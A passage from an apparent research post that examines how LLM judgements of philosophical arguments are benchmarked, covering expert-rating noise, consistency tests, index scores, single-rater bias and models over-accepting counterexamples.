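The figures for the 52 objections suggest that the expert, Cooper, was sometimes wrong. Her first ratings differed from the experts' final average by 0.123. After she rechecked most of them, with access to the best models' ratings but not to other experts', the difference fell to 0.077. The team estimates that a judge who matched the final average would still have differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.126. GPT-5 differed from those first ratings by 0.206, so much of its apparent error could have come from noise in her ratings.

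These figures don't show that the models corrected the expert. Cooper's impression was that rereading helped much more than seeing the models' ratings. Reviewing only the largest differences also favours the models, because it misses mistakes that the expert and the models share, and any correction will usually move the expert's score towards theirs. Reviewing a random sample as well would reduce this bias. The dataset keeps the original scores, so researchers with access could count how often Cooper moved towards the model and how often she kept her score, which would be the nearest thing to a track record on questions without checkable answers.

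### Checking whether a model contradicts itself

Another test needs no expert ratings. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026, measures whether a model's opinions fit together. One of its rules is

P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

A claim A can't be less probable than A and another claim B both being true, because A is true whenever both are. The test asks one copy of the model how probable A is and a separate copy how probable it is that both A and B are true, so the model can't simply adjust its second answer to fit the first.

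Oesterheld, in *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, gives a similar example from decision theory. If evidential decision theory implies taking one box in Newcomb's problem, a model should be at least as confident that taking one box is right as it is in the theory. A model that gives the theory 70% and taking one box 60% has made a mistake somewhere in its reasoning, and a reader can tell without knowing which theory is right.

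ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 consistency rules of 18 types. Models wrote the rules, and an automated process checked them. The researchers also checked and approved 567 of the rules by hand and use only those to score models.

Consistent answers are weaker evidence of good reasoning than inconsistent answers are of bad reasoning. A model that answers "50%" to every question never violates the rule about A and B. A model that has absorbed one school of philosophy could also do well, because the school's members have probably spent years removing contradictions from their views, whether or not those views are true.

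Oesterheld tested how closely consistency tracks good judgement, using 398 reworded objections from LMCA. A consistent model should give the original and the reworded version the same score on average. Because models' answers vary from run to run, two averages will differ a little by chance even if the model treats both versions alike. With *n* answers to each version, Oesterheld therefore estimated the true squared difference as

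(difference between the averages)² − (variance of the first set + variance of the second set) ÷ *n*.

He then divided this by the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset, so that a model couldn't look consistent by giving everything nearly the same score.

Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and errors in judging arguments was 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. Including one extremely inconsistent model lowered the correlation to 0.19. Among 116 set-ups of GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24. A model can give very stable opinions about arguments it can't judge. GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the most consistent models, even though Cooper and colleagues had found that it ranked objections no better than chance.

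### The scores in August 2026

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA and ACCoRD with the capability questions from DTBench, leaving out that benchmark's attitude questions.

| Test | Weight | Estimated highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench capability | 20% | 100 |

On this scale, 0 means random guessing. Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A perfect judge would score only about 85 because the experts' ratings contain noise. The highest possible index score is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

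Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). The best models had nearly reached the limit on DTBench, so most of the remaining gap came from judging arguments and staying consistent. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA scores would start to level off near the limit in about a year.

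The LMCA score counts the experts' ratings as the correct answers, so a model that judged an objection better than the experts did would lose points for it. A high score can therefore show that a model judges objections as well as the raters do, but not that it judges them better.

In the 2025 tests, reasoning at length first made little difference to how well models judged arguments. The researchers measured how often a model ranked two objections to the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to errors where the experts' scores were further apart. Random ratings gave an error of 0.173. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers guessed that developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

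Reasoning helped the newer Claude Opus 4.8 more. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post about a later experiment with LMCA, reports that reasoning lowered the model's error from 0.065 to 0.050 in a small test.

### One main rater and a small circle

The most serious objection to LMCA is that it depends heavily on one person. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 arguments can have more than one, and more than half were rated by only one expert.

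The other raters come from a small circle, and one of the position texts is Oesterheld's own blog post. If models favour one box because they absorbed the views of a particular community, using raters from a similar community could hide the problem. Oesterheld's example of an unsettled question in decision theory is whether evidential approaches are more promising than ones based on "logical causality", or the reverse. Functional decision theory belongs to the second group, but the example leaves out ordinary causal decision theory, which recommends two-boxing, as most decision theorists do. This is a reason to want raters with other views, though one example doesn't show how anyone scores arguments about Newcomb's problem.

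The best reply is that other experts' separate ratings are fairly close to Cooper's. The table shows how far their ratings and GPT-5's differ from her first ratings of the same objections.

| Second rater | Objections rated by both | Second rater's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
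| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

This shows that the scores aren't just one person's taste. It doesn't rule out a shared leaning, because raters who all found the same bad argument convincing would agree with one another. The raters also report that they disagreed far less often because they held opposing views about conclusions than because they interpreted something differently. That may be because arguments are easier to judge, or because the raters seldom hold opposing views. They accept that different raters might have given different results.

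Having committed two-boxers rate the objections about decision theory, without seeing the existing scores, would directly test whether the raters share a leaning. If the two-boxers' scores differed from Cooper's no more than Oesterheld's, Kastner's and Nguyen's do, a shared leaning would be a much smaller worry. If their scores differed more on decision theory but not on other subjects, the existing scores would probably reflect the existing raters' side of the dispute.

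Models can also learn the raters' judgement. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports training Qwen 3.6-27B, a Chinese open model, to predict the expert ratings. Among objections in one held-out set that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower, Qwen initially gave at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Qwen may have been mistaking fluent writing for good argument, but some of LMCA's model-written objections were chosen because other models overrated them, which may also help explain the gap.

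The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the objections, so Qwen hadn't just memorised their phrasing. In a longer run, training on only 262 objections cut its ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053. With so few examples, training probably drew out an ability the model already had. It could also have taught Qwen this particular expert's preferences, and a test against the same expert's ratings can't distinguish the two. The researchers suggest using such judges to reward other models during training. If developers do that, a model's later agreement with these experts will no longer be independent evidence that it judges arguments well.

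### Models that accept too many counterexamples

Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied a similar skill with a different group of raters in *The Counterexample Game*. A model starts from a simple definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun", and looks for a case that the definition gets wrong. One case was a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun but is still playing a game. Another copy of the model then repairs the definition, and the process repeats.

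Five people judged 60 of these counterexamples: the two researchers, a philosopher and a linguist, and three graduate students in philosophy. On average they accepted 32%, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Comparing the model with each person on each counterexample gives 300 pairs of judgements:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 |

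People agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. Readers should therefore trust this model more when it defends a definition than when it reports a counterexample. If newer models have the same tendency, some of their disagreements with experts may come from objections that don't work.

The five people didn't agree closely with one another either. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each person. Opus was therefore about as good as another person at predicting which counterexamples someone would accept, but it had a much lower standard for accepting them. The agreement figures can't show whether the people were too strict or the model too lenient.

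Their reasons provide some evidence. One counterexample involved children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people denied that this was a game, but Opus classed it as one, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists do. LMCA's rubric gives no credit for an appeal to experts. Opus also appealed to ordinary usage, which is a better reason because how people use a word is evidence of what it means.

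When three older models took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after about the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%, so most of the later repairs dealt with problems that didn't exist. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the same game, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

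### Using rated arguments on Newcomb's problem

Researchers could use rated arguments to test whether a model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem favors arguments for its own side. They would collect bad arguments for each choice and keep only those that both one-boxers and two-boxers consider bad. A model that had weighed the two sides fairly should reject bad arguments for one box about as often as bad arguments for two. If it accepted 60% of the bad arguments for one box and 20% of those for two, its answer would look more like the result of bias than of weighing the arguments.

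This test would leave out the arguments that the two camps rate differently, and the choice between one box and two may depend on those. Cooper and colleagues ran into the same limit with LMCA. If a text rests entirely on the claim that people should take one box, and an objection simply denies that claim, the rater has to decide who is right about Newcomb's problem in order to score the objection.
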